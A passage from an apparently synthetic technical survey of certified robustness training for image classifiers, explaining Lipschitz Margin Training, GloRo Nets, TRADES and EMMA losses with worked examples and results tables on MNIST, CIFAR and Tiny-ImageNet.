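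In practice, a norm penalty is combined with a classification loss, and that loss widens the margins. But the balance between the two depends on λ, which doesn't correspond to any distance in the input, whereas ε is the radius the user wants. Luo and colleagues therefore classify LMT as class-margin regularization. Some early evidence suggests that a penalty alone does badly. Leino and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Huster and co-workers in which penalizing the weight norms of a two-layer network gave poor results on MNIST.

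### When ε is too large

Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that a constant function becomes optimal when ε is extremely large. They describe LMT as an interpolation between an ordinarily trained network, which is expressive but far from smooth, and a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless.

With two classes of equal size this is easy to prove. Pair each image x of one class with an image x′ of the other, and let d be the distance between them. The difference of the two logits can change by at most √2 L d on the way from x to x′, and it has to change sign if the network is to classify both correctly. So the margins at x and x′ add up to at most √2 L d. Subtract the shift of √2 ε L from each, and their average is at most

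√2 L (d/2 − ε).

If ε is larger than d/2 for every pair, this is negative for any L above zero and becomes more negative as L grows. A constant network with two equal logits has L = 0 and a loss of ln 2 on every image. Because cross-entropy is convex and falls as the shifted margin grows, no other network has a lower average loss.

A loose Lipschitz bound can flatten a network even at the small radii in common use, which are well below half the distance between classes. The half-distance limit applies to the true Lipschitz constant, but the shift uses the computed bound. If that bound is ten times too large, the shift is the same as with an exact bound and a radius of 10ε.

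### Stabilizing the training

The shift is largest at the start, before training has reduced L. In the earlier ten-layer example with a bound of 59,049, the shift is 835 even at ε = 0.01, and the differences between the logits are tiny by comparison. Tsuzuku and colleagues found two remedies by experiment.

They start with a small ε and raise it linearly to its target over the first five epochs (passes through the training set). They also multiply the shift by a factor α, which is the margin divided by √2 ε L, cut off below at 0 and above at 1. This has three effects:

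- If the network misclassifies the image, α is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one.
- If the network classifies the image correctly but cannot certify it, the shift shrinks until the strongest rival exactly ties with the true class.
- If the network certifies the image, α is 1 and the full shift applies.

The network thus learns to classify an image before it has to certify it. In the example at ε = 1.58, α is 1.8/4.47, or 0.40. The shifted logits are 3.0, 3.0 and 2.3 instead of 3.0, 5.67 and 4.97. The loss falls from 3.12 to 0.91, and its derivative with respect to L falls from 2.14 to 0.54. If the true class has a strictly larger shifted logit than every other class, the certificate still holds, because an uncertified image can at best produce a tie.

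The gradient treats α as a constant, although α depends on L. For an image that is classified correctly but not certified, α times √2 ε L equals the margin, so if the gradient also passed through α, L would cancel and the penalty would no longer push L down.

### The experiments of 2018

The rise in the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, mentioned earlier, comes from a small network with two convolutional and two dense layers, tested on MNIST. Because Tsuzuku and colleagues use the true-class margin, a median of 1.02 means that certified accuracy is about 50% at ε = 1.02. A single pixel can change by at most 1, so the certificate rules out every one-pixel attack on more than half of the test images. At the median, attacks on the LMT network needed perturbations about 1.7 times as large as the certified radius.

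The result was weaker in the l∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one pixel. An l2 radius of 1.02 guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.036. Kolter and Wong had trained the same architecture to resist l∞ changes of 0.1 on more than 94% of examples, though using much more computation. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that their l∞ result is weaker and say their method is aimed at l2.

Their larger test used a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They believed it was the largest network anyone had tried to certify. They set ε to 0.01 and compared LMT with three ways of restraining the weights. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack with 100 iterations and no random restarts. The table gives percent accuracy without perturbation and at three perturbation sizes.

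| Perturbation size | LMT | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularization | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

LMT lost about two points of clean accuracy, more than doubling the error rate from 1.7% to 3.6%. At perturbation size 0.5, it kept 55.11% accuracy, while weight decay kept 20.98%. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from the margin term, because LMT was also the only one of the four methods to count batch normalization in its bound.

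The 55.11% is accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, and a stronger attack might lower it. The certified radius exceeded 0.029 for just over half of the test images. A perturbation of that size could change a single colour value by about 7 grey levels, and the attack size of 0.5 is about 17 times as large. The other three methods could not certify a radius of 0.029 for half of the images.

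Tsuzuku and colleagues then tried to certify larger radii, with ε = 0.1. They also replaced each stride-2 1 × 1 convolution with 2 × 2 average pooling followed by a 1 × 1 convolution. By the rule for pooling layers, this halves that path's bound for the same weights. The median certified radius passed 0.08, enough to guarantee that changing 400 values by one grey level each would not change the prediction, but accuracy fell to 86%. Compared with the previous network, the median radius was less than three times as large, and there were nearly four times as many errors.

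### What others measured

Within months, Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki (2018) reported in *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples* that LMT was difficult to train at larger radii. On MNIST with ε = 1.0, the loss of a network with four dense layers did not fall for the first 30 epochs, and a network trained at ε = 0.5 could not classify the digits at all. On SVHN, with the same kind of wide residual network, test accuracy was 78.5% at ε = 0.2 and 70.0% at ε = 1.0, compared with 97.5% without robust training.

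Ono and colleagues blamed over-regularization and proposed adding the shift only to the highest-scoring wrong class. The guarantee is the same, since a true class that scores at least √2 ε L above that class scores at least as far above the others. The variant reached the required average margin on MNIST after 5 epochs instead of about 35, and its SVHN accuracy was 93.6% and 91.2% at the two radii. However, they tested robustness with attacks rather than certified accuracy, and plain LMT did slightly better on SVHN against perturbations larger than 0.7. They left a theoretical explanation to future work. Their listing of LMT also omits both stabilizing techniques, so the trouble at ε = 0.5 may be specific to LMT without them, especially as Tsuzuku and colleagues had certified a median radius twice that size on MNIST.

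The more damaging figures come from *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020). The paper trained LMT networks at the usual radii, 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10, and compared them with CAP, a slower method based on convex relaxation. All figures are percentages, and PGD is a gradient-based attack.

| Data and network | LMT clean | LMT under PGD | LMT certified | CAP under PGD | CAP certified |
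|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 86.48 | 53.56 | 40.55 | 62.25 | 43.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 56.49 | 49.83 | 37.20 | 55.67 | 50.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 63.05 | 58.32 | 38.11 | 56.20 | 50.87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | 61.33 | 56.39 | 33.35 | 56.77 | 51.63 |

Lee and colleagues' own method, which tightens the bound around each input, certified 47.95% on MNIST and between 49.58% and 51.30% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, LMT produced a constant model, although ε was only 36/255.

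On CIFAR-10, LMT's weakness seems to come more from its certification than from the networks it trains. On the two larger networks, LMT withstood PGD about as well as CAP, or slightly better, but certified 13 to 18 percentage points fewer images. Its certified accuracy was lowest on the wide residual network, as one would expect if the bound gets looser for more complicated networks.

Lee and colleagues blame the global bound, and in *Supplementary Material for Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020) they give two reasons why it is loose. The bound assumes that every linear layer stretches a perturbation by its largest singular value, although most directions stretch less. It also doesn't account for ReLU removing negative values, which shrinks the set of reachable outputs. Because of this overestimate, training forces L lower than robustness requires, and the network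 can no longer change its scores sharply near a decision boundary. Consistent with this, a network trained with their tighter bound had a Lipschitz constant 17.2% larger than one trained without it.

These measurements of LMT come from a competitor's paper. According to the meta-review published with it (NeurIPS, 2020), the reviewers first found the experimental comparisons problematic, then accepted the rebuttal and agreed on a weak acceptance. The explanation is also incomplete, because a global bound does not by itself limit a network to LMT's results. A year later, Leino and colleagues used the same kind of bound and matched or exceeded the certified accuracy of both competing methods, even on ReLU networks.

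## GloRo Nets

Leino and colleagues published GloRo Nets in 2021, three years after LMT. GloRo Nets also certify with a global Lipschitz bound, but they add an extra output to the network, the bottom class ⊥, instead of shifting the logits of the wrong classes as LMT does. Whenever the bound does not prove that the prediction is robust at radius ε, ⊥ has the highest score and the network abstains from classifying the input.

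### The bottom logit

Let j be the class with the highest ordinary logit at x. For any other class i, the margin Lipschitz constant Kⱼᵢ bounds how fast fⱼ − fᵢ can change, so class i can gain at most εKⱼᵢ on class j within distance ε. The logit of ⊥ is the highest score that any rival reaches after receiving its full gain:

f⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of ( fᵢ(x) + ε Kⱼᵢ ).

The GloRo Net outputs the ordinary logits together with f⊥ and predicts the largest. A tie between j and ⊥ counts as ⊥.

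In the earlier example, the logits are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, and the pairwise constants of the first class are 1.5 against the second class and 2.8 against the third. At ε = 0.3, adding ε times each constant to the corresponding rival's logit gives 1.65 and 1.34. The score of ⊥ is the larger value, 1.65, so the first class still has the highest score. At ε = 1.58, the same calculation gives 3.57 and 4.92, so ⊥ has the highest score, 4.92.

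To prove that every prediction other than ⊥ is certified, suppose that the GloRo Net predicts an ordinary class at x. That class must be j, because every other class i satisfies fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(x) + εKⱼᵢ ≤ f⊥(x) and so cannot beat ⊥. Hence fⱼ(x) > f⊥(x). Now take any x′ within ε of x and any rival i. Then

fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′) ≥ fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) − εKⱼᵢ ≥ fⱼ(x) − f⊥(x) > 0.

The first step uses the definition of Kⱼᵢ, and the second uses f⊥(x) ≥ fᵢ(x) + εKⱼᵢ. Class j therefore keeps the highest ordinary logit everywhere within ε of x. The proof requires each Kⱼᵢ to be a true upper bound, so a bug in the code that computes it can produce false certificates.

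This is equivalent to the pairwise certificate, since fⱼ exceeds f⊥ exactly when every ratio (fⱼ − fᵢ)/Kⱼᵢ exceeds ε. It is convenient because it makes certification part of classification. If we count ⊥ as a wrong answer, the GloRo Net's ordinary accuracy on a test set is the certified accuracy of the underlying network.

Leino and colleagues first present a simpler version that uses Kᵢ + Kⱼ in place of Kⱼᵢ, where Kᵢ bounds how fast the logit fᵢ can change. The sum assumes that the winning logit falls as fast as it can while the rival rises as fast as it can. The pairwise version is tighter when the two logits tend to move together, as in the earlier example of a last layer with similar weight rows.

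### Global robustness

The name "GloRo" comes from global robustness. The usual property, local robustness at x, requires the prediction to stay the same everywhere within ε of x. A classifier that uses more than one class can't have this property at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Global robustness avoids this problem by allowing the classifier to answer ⊥.

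A classifier is globally robust at ε if any two inputs within distance ε of each other receive the same class, or at least one of them receives ⊥. The regions of two different classes must therefore have a band at least ε wide between them where the classifier outputs ⊥.

A GloRo Net built with radius ε/2 is globally robust at ε. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ at most ε apart, and suppose the GloRo Net gives them the ordinary classes c₁ and c₂. Their midpoint is at most ε/2 from each. By the certificates at x₁ and x₂, the underlying network must predict both c₁ and c₂ at the midpoint. The underlying network predicts only one class at any point, so c₁ = c₂.

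A classifier of single numbers with logits f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = −x has its decision boundary at 0. The difference between the logits, 2x, has an exact Lipschitz constant of 2. For global robustness at ε = 1, we build ⊥ with radius 0.5. ⊥ then has the highest logit, or ties for it, wherever 2|x| ≤ 2 × 0.5, which is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, with a width of exactly 1. With a loose bound of 4 instead of 2, the interval would run from −1 to 1. The classifier would still be globally robust, but it would reject twice as many inputs as necessary.

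A classifier that always answers ⊥ is also globally robust, so the property is useful only together with accuracy. Training aims to put the ⊥ regions where there are few or no real images.

Global robustness doesn't stop an attacker from causing refusals. If a GloRo Net built with radius ε accepts an image, a perturbation within ε can still move the image into the ⊥ region, but can't make the network accept a different class. The guarantee also holds if the attacker altered the image by at most ε before it reached the network. If the network accepts the altered image, the certificate covers everything within ε of it, including the original, so the underlying network would have predicted the same class for the original.

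### Training with cross-entropy

To train a GloRo Net, Leino and colleagues append a zero to each label vector, so that ⊥ is never the right answer, and apply an ordinary classification loss. With cross-entropy and true class t, the loss is

log(1 + Σ over i ≠ t of exp(fᵢ − fₜ) + exp(f⊥ − fₜ)).

Without the last term, this is the usual cross-entropy. The last term is large when the network cannot certify its prediction.

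Suppose the true class in the example is the first one. The ordinary loss is 0.22. The GloRo loss is 0.41 at ε = 0.3 and 2.09 at ε = 1.58, where softmax gives ⊥ a probability of 0.85.

The last term contributes a gradient only through the class that attains the maximum in f⊥. At ε = 1.58 this is the third class, which has the lowest logit. The derivative of the loss is 0.86 with respect to the third class's logit and 0.02 with respect to the second's. The derivative with respect to the Lipschitz bound for the first and third classes is ε times the probability of ⊥, or 1.34. A training step therefore widens the logit gap between these two classes, which limits the certified radius, and lowers their Lipschitz bound.

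Leino and colleagues count this as an advantage over LMT, because their loss does not penalize classes whose boundaries are far from x. A later loss, EMMA, again penalizes every rival class.

### When the prediction is wrong

LMT measures the shift from the true class, whereas a GloRo Net computes the score of ⊥ from the predicted class. The two classes are the same when an image is classified correctly. When an image is misclassified, the true class is one of the competing classes in the formula for f⊥, and its logit may determine the score of ⊥.

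Suppose the third class in the example is the true one. The network wrongly predicts the first class, and at ε = 1.58 the score of ⊥, f⊥, is the true class's logit plus 4.42. Raising the true logit raises f⊥ by the same amount, so the last term of the loss stays at exp(4.42). Training can reduce this term only by lowering the Lipschitz constant.

As a result, training corrects the mistake less strongly. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the true logit is −0.93, so a training step pushes that logit up strongly. Under the GloRo loss, it is only −0.14, while the derivative with respect to the Lipschitz constant is still 1.34. Training at a large ε on a misclassified image therefore mostly lowers the Lipschitz constant and does little to fix the error. The scaling factor α in LMT prevents a similar problem by removing the shift on misclassified images.

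Raising ε gradually from zero over the first half of training helps here, and Leino and colleagues did this for most of their networks with MinMax activations. They also found that a few epochs of ordinary training at the start sometimes helped.

### The TRADES variant

Leino and colleagues obtained higher certified accuracy in most cases with a second loss, adapted from an adversarial training method called TRADES. It separates the goal of correct predictions from the goal of robust ones:

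loss = CE(f(x), t) + λ · KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x)).

Here CE is the cross-entropy of the ordinary logits f, f̄ is f with the extra logit f⊥ added, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term rewards correct classification, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes predictions not proved robust, without using the label. The original TRADES may underestimate the robust error because its search for a bad perturbation can miss the worst one. The GloRo version uses the Lipschitz bound instead, so it can only overestimate the error.

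The printed formula needs some interpretation, because f̄ has one more output than f. If the ordinary network gives ⊥ probability zero, the divergence in the printed order is infinite. In the opposite order it is finite. Let q be the probability that softmax gives ⊥ in the GloRo Net. Adding ⊥ multiplies the probability of every ordinary class by 1 − q, so the divergence equals −log(1 − q), and the loss becomes

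−log pₜ − λ log(1 − q),

where pₜ is the true class's probability without ⊥. In the GloRo Net, that probability is pₜ(1 − q). With λ = 1, the loss is therefore exactly the GloRo cross-entropy. A smaller λ puts more weight on getting the class right, and a larger λ puts more weight on proving the prediction.

On this reading, the misclassified image in the last example also shows why λ should start small. The derivative with respect to the true logit depends on λ as follows:

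| λ | Derivative with respect to the true logit |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | −0.93 |
| 0.1 | −0.86 |
| 1 (GloRo cross-entropy) | −0.14 |
| 2 | +0.65 |

At λ = 2 the sign of this gradient has changed, so a training step that follows it lowers the logit of the true class. A network that still misclassifies many images could get stuck if λ were this large from the start.

In the documentation for their software library *gloro*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson similarly recommend starting with a small λ and raising it so that the network learns to be accurate as well as robust. In the 2021 experiments with MinMax activations, λ rose from 0.1 to 2 on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and from 1.2 to 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at 1.2, where the loss is close to plain cross-entropy.

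Leino and colleagues compared the two losses directly on ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES variant raised certified accuracy from 49.3% to 51.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 70.7% to 67.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 13.2% to 15.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 31.3% to 27.4%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, both losses certified 94.6%. The choice of loss thus matters most on the harder datasets, where the extra certificates cost clean accuracy. (The Tiny-ImageNet networks also differed in the number of epochs and some other settings, so the loss may not explain the whole difference there.)

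### The 2021 results

Leino and colleagues compared GloRo Nets with randomized smoothing and with KW and BCP, the two methods that had the best deterministic certificates in earlier comparisons. KW, by Wong and colleagues, bounds the effect of a perturbation with a second, "dual" network derived from a convex relaxation. It appeared as CAP in the LMT comparison. BCP, by Lee and colleagues, tightens the Lipschitz bound around each input.

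Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under the PGD attack and certified accuracy, in percent. The ReLU row uses the TRADES variant.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, ε = 1.58 | CIFAR-10, ε = 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, MinMax | 99.0 / 97.8 / 95.7 | 97.0 / 81.9 / 62.8 | 77.0 / 69.2 / 58.4 | 35.5 / 32.3 / 22.4 |
| GloRo, ReLU | 98.7 / 97.4 / 94.6 | 92.8 / 67.0 / 51.9 | 67.9 / 61.3 / 51.0 | 27.4 / 25.6 / 15.6 |
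| KW | 98.9 / 97.8 / 94.0 | 88.1 / 67.9 / 44.5 | 60.1 / 56.2 / 50.9 | ran out of memory |
| BCP | 93.4 / 89.5 / 84.7 | 92.4 / 65.8 / 47.9 | 65.7 / 60.8 / 51.3 | 28.8 / 26.6 / 20.1 |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.8 / – / 97.4 | 99.0 / – / 59.1 | 74.1 / – / 64.2 | 23.4 / – / 16.9 |

GloRo Nets with MinMax activations certified more images than KW and BCP in every setting, beating the better of the two by 14.9 points on MNIST at the larger radius and by 7.1 points on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy was also higher, by 11.3 points on CIFAR-10.

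This was surprising because BCP uses a local bound, which is always at least as tight as a global one for the same network. Leino and colleagues conclude that their loss is the better training objective despite its looser bound. They also prove that a global bound can in principle certify as much as a local one.

Smoothing certified more images on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10, and GloRo Nets certified more in the other two settings. Leino and colleagues note that smoothing typically runs with an error rate of about 0.1%, so a few false certificates are likely in a test set of thousands of images.

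On CIFAR-10, two methods that make each layer norm-preserving had slightly higher certified accuracy than the GloRo Net's 58.4%. BCOP reached 58.7%, and Cayley, which appeared at about the same time as GloRo, reached 59.1%. Leino and colleagues took these figures from the original papers and warn that differences in architecture and data handling make the comparisons rough. They later listed a GloRo result of 60.0% on CIFAR-10 in their library's documentation. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, BCOP certified 56.7%, compared with the GloRo Net's 62.8%.

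### How much came from MinMax

The comparison with KW and BCP involves both training methods and activation functions, because the GloRo Nets used MinMax and the other two used ReLU. MinMax sorts its inputs in pairs, so it turns (2, −1) into (−1, 2) and keeps both values, whereas ReLU turns the same pair into (2, 0) and loses the −1.

ReLU and MinMax both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound is the same for both. But where ReLU outputs zero, a small change to its input has no effect, so the network is flatter there than the bound implies. MinMax only reorders values, which preserves the norm of the gradient, so a network that uses it can get closer to the maximum steepness the bound allows. Anil and co-workers, who proposed sorting activations for this purpose, showed that networks built with them can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant.

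On CIFAR-10, replacing MinMax with ReLU lowered the GloRo Net's certified accuracy from 58.4% to 51.0%, about level with KW and BCP, so its whole lead on this dataset depended on MinMax. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, the ReLU network still led BCP by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 14.9 for the MinMax network.

Leino and colleagues write that GloRo Nets with ReLU match or outperform KW and BCP, but on Tiny-ImageNet they report that the ReLU network certified 15.6% and BCP 20.1%.

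The advantage GloRo Nets gain from MinMax is partly fair, because their certification method works with any activation whose Lipschitz constant has a known bound. They can therefore benefit from better activations without a new certification method. The analyses behind KW and BCP are specific to ReLU, and adapting them to MinMax would take substantial work.

### Costs

The following figures are for CIFAR-10. Training time is the reported time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs.

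| Method | Total training time | Training memory per image | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 MB | – |
| GloRo, MinMax | 1.5 hours | 3.6 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| BCP | 2.6 hours | 12.7 MB | 5.8 seconds |
| KW | 8.6 hours | 100.9 MB | 42 minutes |
| Randomized smoothing | about the same as ordinary training | – | 10.2 hours |

A GloRo Net needs one forward pass for each of the 10,000 test images, while smoothing has to classify up to 100,000 noisy copies of each.

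GloRo Nets have a less clear advantage in training time than in certification time. A GloRo Net took 27 times as long to train as an ordinary network, mostly because it trained for many more epochs. KW ran on a different graphics card because of software compatibility, so its times are not strictly comparable. The memory advantage of GloRo Nets matters more on larger problems. On Tiny-ImageNet, BCP needed 715 MB per image during training, compared with 10.4 MB for a GloRo Net.

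### Guarantees for sets of classes

A GloRo Net outputs the bottom class whenever it can't rule out that a small perturbation would change its prediction, even if the change would be harmless. For example, a photograph may show two subjects, so that either label is acceptable, or the network may confuse a leopard with a jaguar. In *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), Leino and Fredrikson adapt the bottom class to weaker guarantees that allow such changes.

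They start from top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the k highest logits. The obvious counterpart is top-k robustness, which requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same under every perturbation within ε, though the order within the set may change.

For k = 2, however, this isn't weaker than ordinary robustness. In the running example at ε = 0.3, the first class is certified. Suppose the constant between the second and third classes is 2.5. The gap between them is 0.7, but it could shrink by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, so the third class might replace the second, and the network can't certify the top two.

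Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires only that the prediction be top-k robust for some k up to a chosen limit K. With K = 1 this is ordinary robustness, and raising K can only add to the images that qualify.

The new bottom logit takes four steps to compute:

1. For a given k, take each class j in the top k and subtract from its logit the highest value of fᵢ + εKⱼᵢ among the classes i outside the top k.
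2. Keep the smallest of these differences. If it is positive, no outside class can overtake any class in the set, and the set is certified.
3. Repeat for every k from 1 to the limit K, and keep the largest result, m.
4. Set the logit of ⊥ to the highest ordinary logit minus m.

Then ⊥ has the highest score exactly when m is negative, meaning that no set passed the test. For K = 1, the formula reduces to the original f⊥.

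For example, let the logits be 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, with the same constants as before and ε = 0.3. The first class leads the second by 0.2, but this gap could shrink by 0.45, so an ordinary GloRo Net would reject the image. For k = 2, the first class keeps a lead of 2.5 − 0.84 = 1.66 over the third, and the second keeps a lead of 2.3 − 0.75 = 1.55. Thus m is 1.55, ⊥ scores 1.45, and the network accepts the image. Acceptance guarantees that no perturbation within ε can bring the third class into the top two, although one might swap the first two.

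The guarantee doesn't depend on the true label, so it also works in deployment. Leino and Fredrikson contrast this with an earlier top-k method by Jia and co-workers, which uses randomized smoothing and evaluates robustness relative to the true class.

Relaxed top-K robustness allows any classes to form a set, including unrelated ones. Under affinity robustness, the user lists groups of classes that may appear together, and a certified set must lie inside one of them. The 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, can serve as the groups, since each contains five related classes.

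Leino and Fredrikson illustrate the effect on an artificial dataset of points in the plane, with four classes that partly overlap. An ordinary GloRo Net had to reject some points. A network trained for relaxed top-2 robustness labelled the points as accurately as an ordinarily trained classifier. Where two classes overlap, it guarantees only that no perturbation within ε can change the label to a class outside the pair.

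They also report lower refusal rates and higher certified accuracy on real classification problems that suit the weaker guarantees. On CIFAR-100 and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the classes the networks grouped together typically followed a logical structure, even when nobody had specified the groups.

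## Later margin losses and how the losses differ

The score of a GloRo Net's bottom class depends on one rival class at a time, the one that limits the certified radius. Later margin losses differ in which rivals they push away from the true class and how strongly. Some are for networks whose Lipschitz constant changes during training, as in LMT and GloRo Nets. Others are for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1 for any parameters. Because the bound for these networks is fixed at 1, the loss can only widen the margin.

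### EMMA

If the rival class that limits the margin keeps changing, one epoch of GloRo training may undo the previous epoch's progress. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained GloRo Nets with the TRADES variant of the loss and counted the images whose second-highest class differed from the one in the previous epoch. During the first 100 epochs, the class changed for more than 30% of the images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

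Their remedy is Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), a loss that raises the logits of all wrong classes at once. For true class t and wrong class i, it first computes the current certified radius against that class alone:

κᵢ = (fₜ(x) − fᵢ(x)) / Kₜᵢ.

It then clips this radius to lie between 0 and ε. Call the result ε̃ᵢ. The loss is cross-entropy with logit i raised by ε̃ᵢKₜᵢ:

loss = log(1 + Σ over i ≠ t of exp(fᵢ − fₜ + ε̃ᵢKₜᵢ)).

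A class that scores above the true class has a negative radius, so it gets no shift, and the network first has to learn to classify the image correctly. A class that scores below the true class but is not yet certified against gets a shift of κᵢKₜᵢ, which is the gap between the two scores, so it ties with the true class. A class certified against at ε or beyond gets the full shift of εKₜᵢ.

EMMA's radius ε̃ᵢ resembles the factor α in LMT, which also shrinks the shift until the strongest rival ties with the true class. But α reduces the shift by the same factor for every class, whereas EMMA chooses a radius for each class separately. As with α, the gradient treats ε̃ᵢ as a constant. Otherwise, the raised logit of an uncertified class would equal fₜ, and that class would drop out of the gradient.

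In EMMA's definition, every wrong class that scores below the true class gets a shift, and the closest one may get less than the full ε because its current radius is small. Brau and colleagues instead describe EMMA as requiring the large radius only against the closest competitor.

As with LMT, the average loss limits the share of uncertified training images, because at least one wrong class ties with or beats the true class on each of those images after the shift. At test time, the network uses the ordinary GloRo certificate.

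Hu and colleagues also changed the training radius. They started it at a tenth of the test radius, raised it to twice the test radius by the halfway point of training, and kept it there. For certificates at 36/255, the networks trained at 72/255 for the second half.

To test the loss, they trained a plain convolutional network and LiResNet, their residual architecture, with the TRADES variant and with EMMA. Each cell gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

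| Data | Network | GloRo TRADES | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 71.7 / 58.8 | 72.5 / 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.6 / 66.2 | 80.4 / 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 53.4 / 34.0 | 50.6 / 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 57.8 / 37.3 | 54.2 / 37.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Convolutional | 42.2 / 26.6 | 40.0 / 27.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 45.8 / 28.8 | 43.6 / 30.0 |

(Another table in the same paper has 30.3 instead of 30.0 for the last entry.)

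The gain in certified accuracy is small on CIFAR-10 and larger on the datasets with more classes, as expected from the reasoning behind EMMA. But EMMA also lowers clean accuracy on those datasets by 2.2 to 3.6 points. Raising λ in the TRADES loss also puts more weight on certificates, so some of EMMA's gain may come from a different balance between accuracy and robustness rather than from how it treats the rival classes. The comparison does not include GloRo cross-entropy.

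Hu and colleagues also tried the full shift εKₜᵢ on every wrong class, which is the pairwise form of LMT without α. They report, without giving figures, that the full shift regularizes the network more strongly and performs worse overall. They had to weaken the data augmentation or reduce ε to avoid underfitting, and the networks could then overfit.

Having many classes remains a difficulty with EMMA. In a further experiment at the much larger radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets with EMMA on subsets of ImageNet. Both clean and certified accuracy fell by about 30% when the number of classes rose from 100 to the full 1,000, while an ordinarily trained network lost only about 10% in clean accuracy.

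### The hinge loss and a worked comparison

The hinge loss is the simplest margin loss. It equals the shortfall of the margin M from the margin that certification requires:

loss = max(0, √2 ε L − M).

The loss is zero on every certified image. On an uncertified image, the gradient raises the true logit and lowers the strongest rival logit, both at a constant rate, and is zero for all other classes. In the pairwise form, εKₜᵢ replaces √2 ε L for each rival, and the loss uses the largest shortfall.

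To compare the losses, take an image with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, where the first class is the true one. Let all pairwise constants and ε equal 1. The certified radius is 0.5 against the second class and 2.0 against the third, so the network classifies the image correctly but doesn't certify it. The comparison uses the pairwise form of LMT with the full shift.

- Plain cross-entropy uses the logits as they are.
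- LMT raises both wrong logits by 1, so the logits become 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0.
- GloRo leaves the logits alone and adds a bottom class with logit 2.5, which comes from the second class.
- EMMA raises the second logit by 0.5 and the third by 1, so the logits become 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0.
- The hinge loss compares the margin of 0.5 with the required margin of 1.

The next table gives each loss and its derivatives with respect to the three logits and the shared constant K. A training step moves each quantity in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative, so it raises the first logit and lowers the others.

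| Loss | Value | First logit (true) | Second logit | Third logit | Constant K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.555 | −0.43 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0 |
| LMT | 1.104 | −0.67 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| GloRo | 1.221 | −0.71 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| EMMA | 0.862 | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Hinge | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values in the first column measure different things, so a lower value does not mean a better loss. The derivatives are more useful for comparing the losses. The third class, which is already certified at twice the required radius, receives 6% of the total downward push on wrong classes under GloRo, 18% under LMT and 27% under EMMA. GloRo's small share comes from the ordinary cross-entropy terms, which always include every class. EMMA's share is larger than LMT's because EMMA gives the second class only half the shift.

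EMMA also penalizes the Lipschitz constant least, because it requires a radius of only 0.5 against the second class. Once an image is certified against every other class, all its EMMA shifts equal those of LMT, so the two losses are equal.

The losses differ most on misclassified inputs. If the third class in the example is the true one, the other two classes score above it, so EMMA becomes plain cross-entropy, with a loss of 2.555 and no gradient in K. The GloRo derivative in K is still 0.49, and the LMT derivative rises to 0.97. LMT's factor α would remove its shift here, as clipping removes EMMA's.

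With α, LMT would raise both wrong logits by 0.5 in the original example. The loss would be 0.799 and its derivative with respect to K would be 0.28. Both would be lower than EMMA's because the third class would no longer get its full shift.

### The scale of the logits

As explained earlier, multiplying all the logits of a network by a positive constant c multiplies the Lipschitz constants too and leaves every certified radius unchanged. Cross-entropy does change, because softmax depends on the absolute differences between logits:

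loss = log(1 + Σ over i ≠ t of exp(−c(fₜ − fᵢ − εKₜᵢ))).

This is the pairwise LMT loss, and setting ε to zero gives plain cross-entropy. In the worked example, it takes these values:

| Scale c | Constant K | Certified radius | Plain cross-entropy | LMT, ε = 0.3 | LMT, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
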